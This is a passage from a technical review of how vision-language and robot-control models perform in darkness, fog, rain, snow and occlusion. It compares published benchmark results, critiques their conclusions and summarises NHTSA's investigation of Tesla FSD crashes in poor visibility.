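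Accuracy also fell on the pictures without noise, though less. At the milder levels of darkening, multiplying the pixel values would almost restore the originals, so some of the drop probably comes from the models' unfamiliarity with dark images. At the darkest level, rounding to 16 pixel values also removes detail.

At the darkest level, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B missed 89% of the present objects it was asked about, but wrongly reported only 5% of the absent ones. It answered "living room" to 67% of the questions about room type, although living rooms made up 32% of the correct answers. This looks like a default answer. It also gave the colour as "black" 88% of the time, when only 15% of the objects were black. That could be another default answer, or a literal description of nearly black pixels.

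Park and colleagues found that darkness lowered people's scores more than GPT-4o's. They darkened the images in OpenEQA, a test with open-ended questions about what a camera recorded while moving through a home. At the fourth level of darkness, GPT-4o's score fell from 75.0% to 66.8%, while the human score fell from 85.1% to 50.7%. GPT-4o may have used small differences in pixel values that people cannot see on a screen, or it may have guessed better from context. Either way, an image that looks black to a person may still contain usable information.

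*SynDORBench* (2026), another test of VLMs in poor visibility, found a similar drop in performance. No model reached an F1 score of 0.8 at night, though many reached it easily by day. Night-vision enhancement recovered part of the loss. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, smaller models tended to beat larger ones overall.

### Navigation in dim rooms

In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that drives towards a named object in simulated rooms. They first trained a controller using the exact positions of the goal and obstacles. They then trained a small network, called an adapter, to turn a VLM's output into the controller's internal signals, leaving the VLM and the controller unchanged.

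The adapter learned from about 52,000 moments of driving in one room, each with four altered copies of the image. The alterations included changes in colour and contrast, blur and noise. The tests were in a second room with 12 target objects, a different layout and different lighting. Each object had 30 attempts, so each success rate is based on roughly 360 attempts.

| VLM | Default light | Low light | Very low light | Very high light |
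|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.5% | 63.9% | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| SigLIP | 77.1% | 71.3% | 64.6% | 75.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 80.5% | 78.5% | 70.9% | 81.4% |

Very low light reduced the robot's success rate by about 9 percentage points with CLIP, 13 with SigLIP and 10 with SigLIP2. With this many attempts, these losses are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but CLIP's slight gain in low light could easily be. Subedi and colleagues conclude that stronger VLMs make the robot more robust. SigLIP2 had the highest success rate at every light level, but it lost about as many points in very low light as CLIP did. Choosing a better VLM therefore helped more by raising success in general than by reducing the loss in very low light.

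These losses are mild compared with those in the question-answering tests, perhaps because a moving robot can look again from closer up. The simulated images may also have been less noisy than a real camera's would be in an equally dim room, since the experiment varied the strength of the lights and the paper describes no added sensor noise.

### A robot arm from 200 to 20 lux

Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *E-VLA*, tested low light with real lamps and a real robot. They mounted a single DAVIS346 camera on the wrist of an SO100, a low-cost arm with six joints. The camera produces both ordinary images and events, which are signals that a pixel's brightness has just changed. Event pixels respond to relative changes in brightness and need no exposure time, so they can work in light that is too weak for an ordinary image. They need movement, which the wrist supplies. In the team's recordings,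 the rate of events stayed steady as the light faded.

The exposure time and gain were fixed, with exposure at 10 milliseconds, so the images darkened along with the room. Even at 200 lux, which the paper treats as normal light, the average pixel value was only about 60 out of 255. Below 75 lux, most pixels were under 20.

The arm had three tasks: picking up an object and putting it in a cup (Pick-Place), putting objects in different cups by colour (Sorting), and placing one cube on another (Stacking). The team recorded 724 demonstrations, 305 at 200 lux and 419 at 100, 75 or 40 lux. The main model was SmolVLA, a small VLA with about 0.5 billion parameters. Training changed the parts that produce actions but not the VLM inside it.

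For Pick-Place, the team chose 10 test positions once and used them throughout. A trial earned half its credit for picking the object up and half for placing it, so the success rate moves in steps of 5 percentage points. After training on all four light levels, the model that used only images scored as follows:

- 100% at 75 lux
- 80% at 40 lux
- 70% at 35 lux
- 35% at 30 lux
- 0% at 25 and at 20 lux

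Success fell from 100% at 75 lux to 80% at 40 lux and 0% at 25 lux. At 25 and 20 lux, the images were almost entirely clipped to black. Success on Sorting and Stacking also fell to 0% at these levels.

Zhai and colleagues repeated Pick-Place with a stronger model, π0.5, the VLA for household robots from the first section. It did better at 30 lux, with 52.5%, but scored only 10% at 25 lux and 0% at 20 lux. They also used software to darken and blur most of SmolVLA's training images. SmolVLA's average score across the six light levels rose from 47.9% to 51.7%, but it still failed completely at 20 lux.

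The model scored 90% at 30, 25 and 20 lux when it had an extra network for events, called an event adapter. With filters in front of the lamp, this version still reached 80% at 4 lux, but fell to 35% at 2 lux as noise dominated the events. Colour remained a weakness, because events record changes in brightness and do not reliably show a surface's colour. In Sorting, the same version scored 70% at 20 lux.

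### Bright-only and mixed-light training

The experiment also tests premise 3, that scarce training data cause the failures. Zhai and colleagues trained some models only on demonstrations at 200 lux and others on the mixture of light levels, then tested both on Pick-Place.

| Test light | Images only, bright-only training | Images only, mixed-light training | With event adapter, bright-only training | With event adapter, mixed-light training |
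|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75 lux | 65% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| 40 lux | 30% | 80% | 75% | 100% |
| 30 lux | 0% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 45% | 90% |

At 40 lux, the model that used only images scored 30% after bright-only training and 80% after mixed-light training. The camera and the light were the same in both cases, so the images must have contained enough information to score at least 80%, and the lower score was due to the training. The VLM inside the robot's model stayed unchanged, so the improvement came from the demonstrations alone, without any new dark images from the web.

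At 20 lux, mixed-light training made no difference to the model that used only images. It would be tempting to conclude that coverage cannot help at this level, but the comparison does not test that. The paper counts the results after mixed-light training as tests on light levels "included in training", yet the demonstrations it describes go no darker than 40 lux. Neither model had examples from 20 lux. Of the two comparisons, only the one at 40 lux cleanly isolates coverage of the light level tested. (The one at 75 lux does so too, with a smaller gap.)

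The almost black images at 20 lux are still good reason to suspect information loss. With the event adapter, the model scored 90% at 20 lux, so the scene had enough light to do the task with a different sensor. Coverage of lighting conditions mattered for this version too, since mixed-light training doubled its score from 45%. Training at 40 lux and above evidently helped in deeper darkness, as long as some usable signal remained.

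Two details slightly weaken the comparison at 40 lux. Mixed-light training apparently used all the demonstrations, more than twice as many as the bright ones alone, so some of the gain could come from the extra data. However, both models scored 100% at 100 lux, so the bright demonstrations were enough to learn the task. The sample is also small, with only 10 positions. The difference is 10 of 20 half-credits, and these are not independent, because an arm that fails to pick up an object cannot place it. The 50-point gap is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

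### Why other robot arms cope better

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *From Intention to Execution* that recent robot models are relatively robust to changes in lighting, especially if they were trained on varied images. They base this on earlier studies and did not test lighting themselves because it is hard to change in their simulator.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests ten vision-language-action models on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Each version changes one of seven things: the arrangement of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the light, the background, or the quality of the image. The benchmark has 10,030 tasks. Its lighting changes affect the colour and direction of the light, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast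 shadows.

Some models had relatively small drops in success, from 97.1% to 85.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 94.2% to 79.6% for π0. By comparison, a new camera viewpoint reduced π0's success to 15.8%. Other models had much larger drops, including the original OpenVLA, which fell from 76.5% to 4.4%. The average loss across the ten models was about 30 percentage points, so the claim of robustness holds for only some of them.

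The position of the cameras explains part of this spread. OpenVLA-OFT, which uses a fixed camera and a wrist camera, lost 11 points under changed lighting, while a version trained without the wrist camera lost 27. Fei and colleagues also replaced the fixed camera's images with black ones, and three models still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks. When both cameras' images were black, success was close to zero. They argue that the close view from the wrist changes less with the lighting. A wrist camera can't help when the whole room goes dark, as the results from the arm with only a wrist camera show.

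More varied training data only slightly improved performance under changed lighting in this benchmark. After training on over 20,000 additional demonstrations with varied scenes, one version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 92.7% to 94.9% under changed lighting and from 55.6% to 92.8% under changed viewpoints. The lighting score had little room to rise, so its small gain is weak evidence that coverage in the training data is unimportant.

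The conclusions differ mainly because the tests changed different things. Light from a new direction or with a red tint changes how a scene looks, but the image stays bright and has little noise. *Event-VLA* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested darkness by dimming LIBERO's images and adding noise and slight blur. At about one-ninth of the original light, the noise in a mid-grey pixel was as large as the signal, yet π0 still succeeded in 89.3% of trials, down from 94.2%. At 1/27 of the original light, the noise was about four times the signal and success fell to 61.9%.

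Part of this resilience may come from memory. Performance dropped sharply when Fei and colleagues moved the target objects, which suggests that the models had learned where objects usually are. A model that has learned where the soup can usually sits needs only a rough image to confirm that it is there. Liu and colleagues found larger losses on a real arm with four tasks, where π0's success rate was 75% in normal light, 55% in low light and 15% in near-darkness.

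Camera settings may matter even more. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) trained four models, including SmolVLA and π0.5, on 50 demonstrations recorded at about 500 lux. An SO-101, a low-cost arm much like the SO100, had to put a green ball in a basket. It succeeded in 20 of 40 trials at an average of 519 lux and in 19 of 40 at 45 lux. The SO100 with bright-only training succeeded only 30% of the time at 40 lux.

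The two robots received very different images. On the SO-101, average brightness fell by only 3% for the front camera and 19% for the wrist camera, although the room's light was reduced by a factor of 11.5. Both cameras were set to automatic exposure, which most likely compensated for the dimmer light. The SO100's camera had a fixed exposure and gain, so nearly all of the darkness reached the model. The SO-101 result is therefore weak evidence of how well the models handle dark images, because the images they received were not dark.

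The effect could also be moderate, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in success runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 19. Cowling read the camera settings only after the trials and did not repeat them with a locked exposure, so he could only infer the role of automatic exposure. To test a model's own tolerance of darkness, he recommends locking the exposure at the setting used for the demonstrations and reporting the brightness of both the images and the room.

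## Fog, rain and snow

Fog overlays a scene with scattered light, which increases with distance. Rain and snow add streaks and flakes in front of the scene and change how the surfaces behind them look. Most models do worse when researchers add these effects to clear images with software, but denser weather does not always lower scores further. Results from real roads are less regular, and one benchmark's claim of consistent degradation does not match its own figures.

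### How fog hides distant objects

The droplets in fog scatter light. Part of the light from an object never reaches the camera, and the droplets send in daylight from elsewhere instead. One equation describes both effects:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and I is the brightness the camera records. The share of the object's light that gets through, t, depends on the distance d and the fog's density β. Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use this equation in *WeatherReasonSeg* to add fog to clear pictures. The equation assumes even fog and steady light, so it fits a grey morning better than a night when headlights brighten the droplets just ahead of the car.

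The term A · (1 − t) is the same for two surfaces at the same distance, so subtracting their brightnesses cancels it and leaves t times the original difference. With β = 0.02 per metre, contrast falls to exp(−1), or 37%, at 50 metres and to exp(−2), or 14%, at 100 metres. If visibility ends where 5% of the contrast is left, the limit is −ln(0.05) / 0.02, or about 150 metres.

Colour fades at the same rate. Suppose a red door has red, green and blue values of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fog has a brightness of 0.8. At 100 metres in this fog, the door's values are about 0.77, 0.71 and 0.71, which is a pale grey with a trace of pink.

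Given A and t, a program could solve the equation for J and restore the contrast, but this would also amplify the noise. In the earlier door example, the two pixels collected 1,000 photons on the frame and 900 on the panel. If the fog is as bright as the frame, they collect about 1,000 and 986 photons at 100 metres. The difference shrinks from 100 to 14, but its random variation is still about 45, so comparing the two pixels is an unreliable way to tell which surface is darker, even though the image is as bright as before. Averaging over many pixels helps, but distant objects cover few of them.

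In thicker fog, the evidence disappears altogether. The delivery robot in the first section could see its door only from six metres away, which implies a β of about 0.5. At fifteen metres, where the human operator used to begin braking, 0.06% of the contrast is left. Even pure black and pure white would then differ by only about a seventh of one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels. A model that fails at that distance fails because the image has lost the information it needs. In the lighter fog, over a third of the contrast survives at 50 metres, so a model that fails there might improve with more foggy examples.

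### How rain and snow differ from fog

A raindrop two millimetres across falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so it leaves a streak 6.5 centimetres long during a 10-millisecond exposure. Because the streak is gone by the next image, a model that combines several images could recover what the streak covered.

Du and colleagues write sparse rain as O = B + S · R, where O is the rainy picture, B is the clear picture, S is the brightness of the streaks, and R is 1 where there is rain and 0 elsewhere. For dense rain, they add many groups of streaks and a veil:

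O = α · (B + streaks) + (1 − α) · A

This resembles the fog equation, except that the factor α is the same for near and distant objects. In their settings, α falls only from 0.9 in light rain to 0.8 in heavy rain.

Neither equation covers drops on the lens, reflections or spray. A drop on the lens or windscreen stays in place over many images. It is too close to be in focus, so it blurs a whole patch of the scene and can hide a pedestrian there until a wiper passes. Wet asphalt reflects traffic lights and headlights, which adds false lights to the image and can hide lane markings. Spray from a lorry acts like a small patch of dense fog that moves with the traffic and is thickest around the vehicle the driver most needs to see.

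In *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for combinations of streak density, length, direction, blur and uneven lighting that mislead VLMs. The large losses they found are therefore for worst-case rain, not typical rain.

Snowflakes are slower and brighter than raindrops and appear as blobs of various sizes. Du and colleagues multiply the clear image by a factor γ, which falls from 0.80 in light snow to 0.55 in heavy snow, and then add layers of flakes. Their equation leaves out lying snow, which changes the scene itself by covering kerbs and lane markings. Removing the falling flakes from the image would not bring the markings back.

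### Weather that changes during a drive

Most datasets give each picture a single weather label, but a car can drive from sunshine into fog within seconds. At 25 metres per second with 150 metres of visibility, a car covers the visible road in six seconds. If β then triples to 0.06, visibility falls to 50 metres, or two seconds. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 77 metres to stop, so it has to slow down before it enters the denser fog. To learn this from demonstrations, a model needs recordings of drivers approaching a fog bank, not just pictures taken inside one.

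Rain streaks disappear when a shower stops, but the wet road and the spray remain.

Kondapally, Kumar and Mohan (2026), in *Eyes on the Road, Words in the Changing Skies*, argue that driving datasets represent changes in weather poorly. They used a generative model to create 16 transitional states, such as cloudy to rainy and foggy to sunny, and added captions and question-answer pairs by hand. Their model scored well on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. These scores are a weak guide to safety, because a description that replaces "fog is closing in" with "fog is clearing" keeps most of the right words but would lead a driver to do the wrong thing.

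### Finding the object that a question describes

WeatherReasonSeg tests whether a model can mark the pixels of an object that a question describes indirectly. When asked for a vehicle suitable for transporting construction materials, a model marked a temporary barrier instead. Each image's score is the overlap between the model's region and the correct region, divided by the total area they cover. Du and colleagues average the scores over all images and report the result out of 100.

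The first part of the benchmark adds fog, rain and snow at three levels to images from an existing dataset. It tests Grounded SAM, which finds objects by matching them to text, and three systems that use a VLM to work out which object the question means. Their scores on the test set are as follows.

| Model | Clear | Heavy fog | Heavy rain | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded SAM | 21.3 | 12.8 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
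| LISA-7B | 48.7 | 39.4 | 38.7 | 36.6 |
| Seg-R1 | 55.3 | 43.4 | 41.5 | 35.4 |
| Seg-Zero-7B | 57.5 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 45.7 |

Since the picture and the question stay the same, the added weather must account for the losses. Du and colleagues conclude that performance falls steadily as the weather gets worse, but Seg-R1 is an exception. It scored higher in moderate weather than in light weather in all three conditions, on both the validation and the test set. In snow on the test set, its score rose from 37.7 to 44.2, then fell to 35.4.

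The paper also ranks snow as the most harmful condition, followed by fog and then rain. Heavy rain, however, lowered every model's score more than heavy fog did. Such rankings mean little, because "heavy" fog and "heavy" rain are not matched in severity. The fog settings are also hard to relate to real fog. The paper gives β as 0.32, 1.2 and 2.0 without a unit. If these values were per metre, visibility in heavy fog would be 1.5 metres, so the distances are probably on a relative scale. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, the most distant point of a picture keeps 73% of its contrast in light fog and 14% in heavy fog.

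On that reading, light fog removes little information, yet it accounts for much of the drop in score. LISA's score fell from 48.7 to 41.8 in light fog and only to 39.4 in heavy fog. Unfamiliarity with foggy pictures could explain this early drop better than information loss can. Side effects of the software, such as errors in the estimated distances, could also explain it.

The second part of the benchmark has 35,910 questions about real pictures from ACDC, the small dataset of fog, night, rain and snow. Seg-Zero scored 40.6 in fog, 35.1 in rain, 36.8 in snow and 28.9 at night. It scored much higher, 57.5, on clear pictures, but those come from a different dataset with different questions, so the gap does not measure the effect of weather. Among the ACDC conditions, all four models scored highest in fog and most scored lowest at night, although Du and colleagues name night and fog as the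 most harmful real conditions.

They also compare the models with SAM2, a segmentation model that scored between 74.8 and 82.2 on the same pictures. They infer from this that the weakness is in reasoning about the scene, not in extracting visual features. But SAM2 received the correct location of each object while the other models had to find it, which would produce a large gap in clear weather too.

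The same caution applies to comparing question types. In rain, Seg-Zero scored 41.2 on questions about an object's function and 31.8 on questions about which object meets a need, using a metric that gives large objects more weight. When each image counts equally, the gap shrinks from about nine points to two. Without clear-weather scores, there is no way to tell whether rain widened the gap.

### Simulated docks and the effect of intensity

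*SenseWeather* (Ke, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using a clear and a degraded picture of the same simulated scene, taken from the same position. The scenes are an island base, three docks and an oil refinery, full of containers, cranes and vehicles. The main test set has 500 pictures in severe rain, snow, dust or fog and 125 in darkness. Ke and colleagues built it to test ways of restoring degraded pictures with other sensors, but the scores without restoration are useful here.

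Two sizes of Qwen3-VL had to count objects, determine whether an object was present, and identify a marked object from four options.

| Task | 2B, clear | 2B, degraded | 4B, clear | 4B, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 55.6% | 45.7% | 48.2% | 30.4% |
| Presence | 73.5% | 73.8% | 76.4% | 74.2% |
| Identification | 74.1% | 56.5% | 75.7% | 65.8% |

In identification, the smaller model lost over a third of its lead over random guessing, and the larger one lost about a fifth. Counting scores also fell, and the larger model counted worse than the smaller one even in clear pictures. Presence scores hardly changed, plausibly because the outline of a crane is enough to confirm that one is there, while counting containers requires seeing the edges between them. The presence scoring gives equal weight to present and absent objects, so always answering "yes" would earn only 50%.

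Models that draw boxes around named objects also lost accuracy. Grounding DINO's average precision fell from 42.1% to 30.9%, and Florence-2's from 24.2% to 15.0%. These figures are averaged over both weather and darkness, so they do not show the effect of fog or rain alone.

In a separate study of intensity, Ke and colleagues fixed ten viewpoints and increased the intensity of rain, snow, dust and fog from 0.1 to 1.0 in ten steps. The pictures differed more from the clear originals at almost every step. The accuracy of the five detectors was only weakly related to intensity and often rose as the weather got worse. Ke and colleagues conclude that weather intensity does not measure how difficult a picture is for a model.

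That conclusion is plausible, since thin fog over the object in question can matter more than thick fog over the background. But the evidence is limited. Each combination of weather and intensity has only ten pictures, so one or two changed detections can reverse the direction of a curve. The simulator's rain and snow also alter the pictures much less than its fog and dust do, so there is less of a trend to find. Still, the fog equation implies that although accuracy may fluctuate while most of the contrast remains, it must fall once fog completely hides the object.

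### Planning a path through synthetic weather

In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) added fog, rain, snow and other disturbances to nuScenes validation data and asked seven systems to plan a car's path for the next three seconds. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path, along with the collision rate.

| System | Error: clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Collisions: clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
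|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.05 | 0.13% | 0.56% | 0.59% | 0.69% |
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.11 | 0.22% | 0.30% | 0.53% | 0.89% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.29% | 0.44% | 0.46% | 0.49% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 0.58% | 0.57% | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.18% | 0.29% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
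| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.14% | 0.17% | 0.18% | 0.17% |

UniAD and VAD work without a language model, while the other systems use a VLM, including the seventh, a version of RoboDriveVLM that adapts itself during the test. Liao and colleagues conclude that the systems with a VLM are more robust to disturbed sensors. Their collision rates rose less, but a small rise can reflect a high initial rate. OpenEMMA's rate stayed the same in every kind of weather because it was already 0.58% in clear conditions, about as high as UniAD's rate in fog. The paper's most dramatic figure, a ninefold increase in UniAD's collision rate, comes from motion blur, although Liao and colleagues attribute it to extreme weather. The largest increase from weather is about fivefold, for UniAD in snow.

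OpenEMMA is probably also stable because it receives the car's speed and curvature over the previous five seconds. DriveVLM receives the car's path over the previous two seconds. Fog in the images doesn't change these inputs, and assuming that the car will continue its recent motion often gives a good prediction for the next three seconds.

A larger path error also doesn't always mean a worse plan. The human drivers chose their paths in the original weather, before Liao and colleagues added any fog, so a model that slowed down because of the fog would have a larger error. The collision rate avoids this problem but is based on few collisions. The test has fewer than 6,000 frames for each disturbance, so a rise from 0.18% to 0.21% means about two more frames with a collision.

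The clearest contrast is between the two versions of RoboDriveVLM. In fog, the version with cameras saw its error rise from 0.43 to 0.62 metres, while the version with lidar and radar stayed at 0.41 metres. Liao and colleagues also disturbed the lidar data by removing and displacing points, but they don't describe doing the same to the radar data. The advantage of lidar and radar therefore depends on how well their software simulates fog's effect on lidar.

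### Questions about real roads

ObsDriveBench uses real rather than synthetic weather. Yan and colleagues built more than 13,000 test questions from about 1,300 moments in K-Radar's recordings, which include rain, sleet, snow and fog. The models receive the camera image and overhead maps of the lidar and radar measurements. The questions cover how well each sensor captures an object, where objects are relative to each other, and what the car should do.

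Most models were good at choosing a cautious action. Of the 15 off-the-shelf models in the results, 12 scored above 90% on questions about what to do when visibility is poor. Those 12 scored between 50% and 68% when they had to identify the object or area that posed the risk, and between 42% and 79% when they had to judge whether a path was safe. Yan and colleagues interpret this as models knowing that they should be careful without understanding what is dangerous.

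A model that habitually answers "slow down" could produce the same pattern if that is nearly always the correct option. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model, chose the right cautious action 99.6% of the time but correctly judged how visible objects were only 12.2% of the time, so its caution can hardly have come from judging visibility accurately. Comparing its answers in fog and on clear roads would help separate caution from habit, but the paper does not break these scores down by weather.

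It does so only for the questions about how well a sensor captures an object, and those scores cast doubt on the claim of consistent degradation. GPT-5 scored 39.6% in normal weather, 39.1% in rain and 37.8% in fog, but 48.2% in snow and 53.6% in sleet. The figures cover 11 off-the-shelf models, two of which have the same scores as each other in all five kinds of weather. Perception-R1, one of the two, has far higher results for each separate sensor, so its weather scores are probably a copying error.

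Of the ten remaining models, only three did best in normal weather. Compared with normal weather, nine did worse in rain, eight did worse in fog, and six did better in sleet. Many of the losses in rain and fog were only a few points.

Higher scores in sleet probably come from differences in the questions rather than from better vision. Sleet changes how many objects are fully, partly or not at all visible, so a model that tends to answer "partly visible" can score higher when that answer is correct more often. The sleet recordings also come from different drives, with different roads and traffic.

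Yan and colleagues' questions may also favour the models that helped write them. Two open VLMs wrote the first drafts, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro refined the questions and the visibility labels. Gemini then had the highest average of all off-the-shelf models in each of the three areas. People with doctoral-level training checked every question, and at least 97% passed in each area, so most answers are probably correct, but this check may not remove the advantage for those models.

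Yan and colleagues found that additional sensors helped a little. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding the lidar and radar maps to the camera image raised the average score on spatial questions from 44.4% to 48.9%. They also trained their own model on bad-weather questions, and "Whether missing data cause the failures" examines that experiment.

### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and that the driver has to supervise. NHTSA wanted to know whether FSD detects when its cameras no longer give a clear view of the road and warns the driver in time.

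NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first stage of the agency's investigation in March 2026. It lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar environments, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In June 2024, Tesla had begun updating how FSD detects poor visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

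NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. According to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*, the investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that the agency is checking whether six more crashes are connected.

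In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The agency also demanded all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras. The investigation concentrates on glare, fog and airborne dust. A footnote treats ordinary rain and darkness as conditions that a car can overcome with wipers and headlights, so the nine crashes are not evidence about bad weather in general.

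They also cannot show how much poor visibility raises the risk, because that would require the miles driven with FSD in fog or glare. NHTSA requested mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, not by weather. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more fatal crashes and question how much the public can learn from heavily redacted federal records. These crashes belong with the nine only if the records show that visibility was poor.

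The make-up of Tesla's training data is not public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a coverage gap in fog or glare caused the crashes. Information loss could also explain why a car never detected the vehicle ahead, in which case radar might have helped. The late warnings may have another cause, such as a threshold that engineers set too high to avoid false alarms. Tesla's answers about detection distances could narrow down the cause. If FSD stops detecting vehicles at about the distance where fog erases their contrast, information loss is the likelier explanation. If it stops detecting them at a much shorter distance, the software or its training is at fault.

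## Hidden and partly hidden objects

Photographs contain plenty of occlusion, so a lack of examples cannot fully explain why models handle it badly. Many VLMs from 2024 and 2025 fail to detect when part of an object is hidden. Robot models that complete about 90% of simulated tasks complete only 41–57% when something blocks the fixed camera's view of the objects they need. A second camera recovers much of this loss, and better training recovers some of it.

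### What counts as occlusion

*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines occlusion as another object or part of the scene blocking some of the target. It separates occlusion from several similar problems. In truncation, the edge of the image cuts the target off. In clutter, many objects stand close together. In stacking, objects lie on top of one another, so it is hard to tell what supports what. A transparent object may be in full view, but the background shows through it and changes its appearance.

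Turning the camera brings a mug that is cut off by the edge of the image fully into view, but a mug behind a box stays hidden until the camera, the mug or the box moves. A drinking glass can still be hard to see after either step because it is transparent. Drops on the lens also block the view, and moving the camera does not clear them because they move with it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Occ*, measure how much of an object is hidden as

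S = (A_full − A_visible) / A_full

Here A_full is the area the object would cover in the image with nothing in front of it, and A_visible is the area still in view. Three cases test the idea that occlusion is a condition, meaning that it changes how things look but not what they are.

A mug half behind a box has an S of 0.5. It fits the definition easily, and a model that has learned to recognise mugs can identify it from the visible half. But if the box covers the side where a handle would be, a mug and a handleless beaker can look identical, so it is impossible to tell from the image which one it is.

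For a pedestrian wholly behind a van, S is 1. The street can produce the same image with or without the pedestrian, so no model can tell from that image alone whether one is there. *SceneFunRI* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this case from full occlusion with indirect cues, such as a shadow that reveals a person. The hidden person still counts as a pedestrian, as the definition requires, but the safe action depends on something the image does not show.

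In the third case, a robot's wrist camera cannot see a block on a table because the object in the gripper is in the way. A camera across the room would see the block clearly, so the same moment in a demonstration can count as occluded for one camera and clear for another. The robot causes this occlusion itself, at the same stage of every attempt.

### Common in pictures, rare in words

Partial occlusion is common in driving data, as BDD100K's labels show, and slight occlusion is more common than severe occlusion in natural images. But someone who photographs a desk may write "my new mug" and has little reason to add that a box hides the handle, and no one can mention a pedestrian they never saw. A model can therefore train on millions of partly hidden objects without any text about the hidden parts. This is an inference from how people write captions, because we have no count of captions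 that mention hidden things.

Li and colleagues note that the objects and goals are usually visible in LIBERO, BridgeData V2 and CALVIN, three widely used sources of robot tasks. The arm may briefly pass in front of an object, but few demonstrations start with the target out of sight, where the robot would have to search for it or infer its location.

Researchers who test models on occlusion also need to know what is behind the obstacle, so they usually hide something whose appearance or position they have already recorded.

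### Noticing, counting and finding hidden things

In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used photographs with a fully visible target and pasted a generated object into each one, often in front of the target. Their test, O-Bench, has 4,588 multiple-choice questions on 1,365 such images. The best of 22 models, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 62.2%, compared with 89.6% for people and 35% for random guessing.

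Many models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing when asked whether an object was partly hidden. Most of them missed more than half of the real occlusions. This looks like a bias toward answering that objects are fully visible. Captions that describe partly hidden objects as whole could encourage it, but Liu and colleagues did not examine the training data. Average accuracy at choosing the right description of the whole object also fell as more of it was hidden, from 57.3% with less than a fifth hidden to 36.8% with at least two fifths hidden.

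An occlusion score from a counting test can easily reflect some other weakness. *CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tested four VLMs on images in which a black box covered part of a regular pattern, such as rows of bread rolls. The models were told that the pattern continued behind the box and asked for the total. The error is the difference between the predicted and true counts divided by their sum, so an answer of 16 for 20 rolls gives 4/36, or 11%.

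On 924 real photographs, the models' average counting error was 21.1% without the box and 27.4% with it, so they counted poorly even when every object was visible. GPT-4o's error rose only from 13.3% to 14.8%. People given a sample of the covered images had an error of 3.8%.

Pothiraj and colleagues then gave the models object coordinates as text. With the coordinates of the visible objects, GPT-4o's error on the covered images fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, although it still had to work out the hidden part of the pattern. Much of the original error therefore came from reading the visible part of the image. With the coordinates of all objects, the error fell to 2.9%. When an image generator filled in the covered area instead, GPT-4o's error rose from 14.8% to 15.9%.

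Chen and colleagues tested models on objects that are completely out of sight, using 855 tasks from 3D scans of rooms. The model receives an instruction, such as to open the bedside table to the right of a bed, and has to draw a box around the place where the hidden part should be. An answer counts if the box contains the target and covers less than a quarter of the image. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 15.2% of the tasks and people in 66.4%. People saw the same images, so the visible context is often enough for a good guess. Asking Qwen3.5-27B to reason step by step raised its score from 8.0% to 16.8% without further training, but slightly lowered the score of Gemma 3 27B.

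### RoboStressBench

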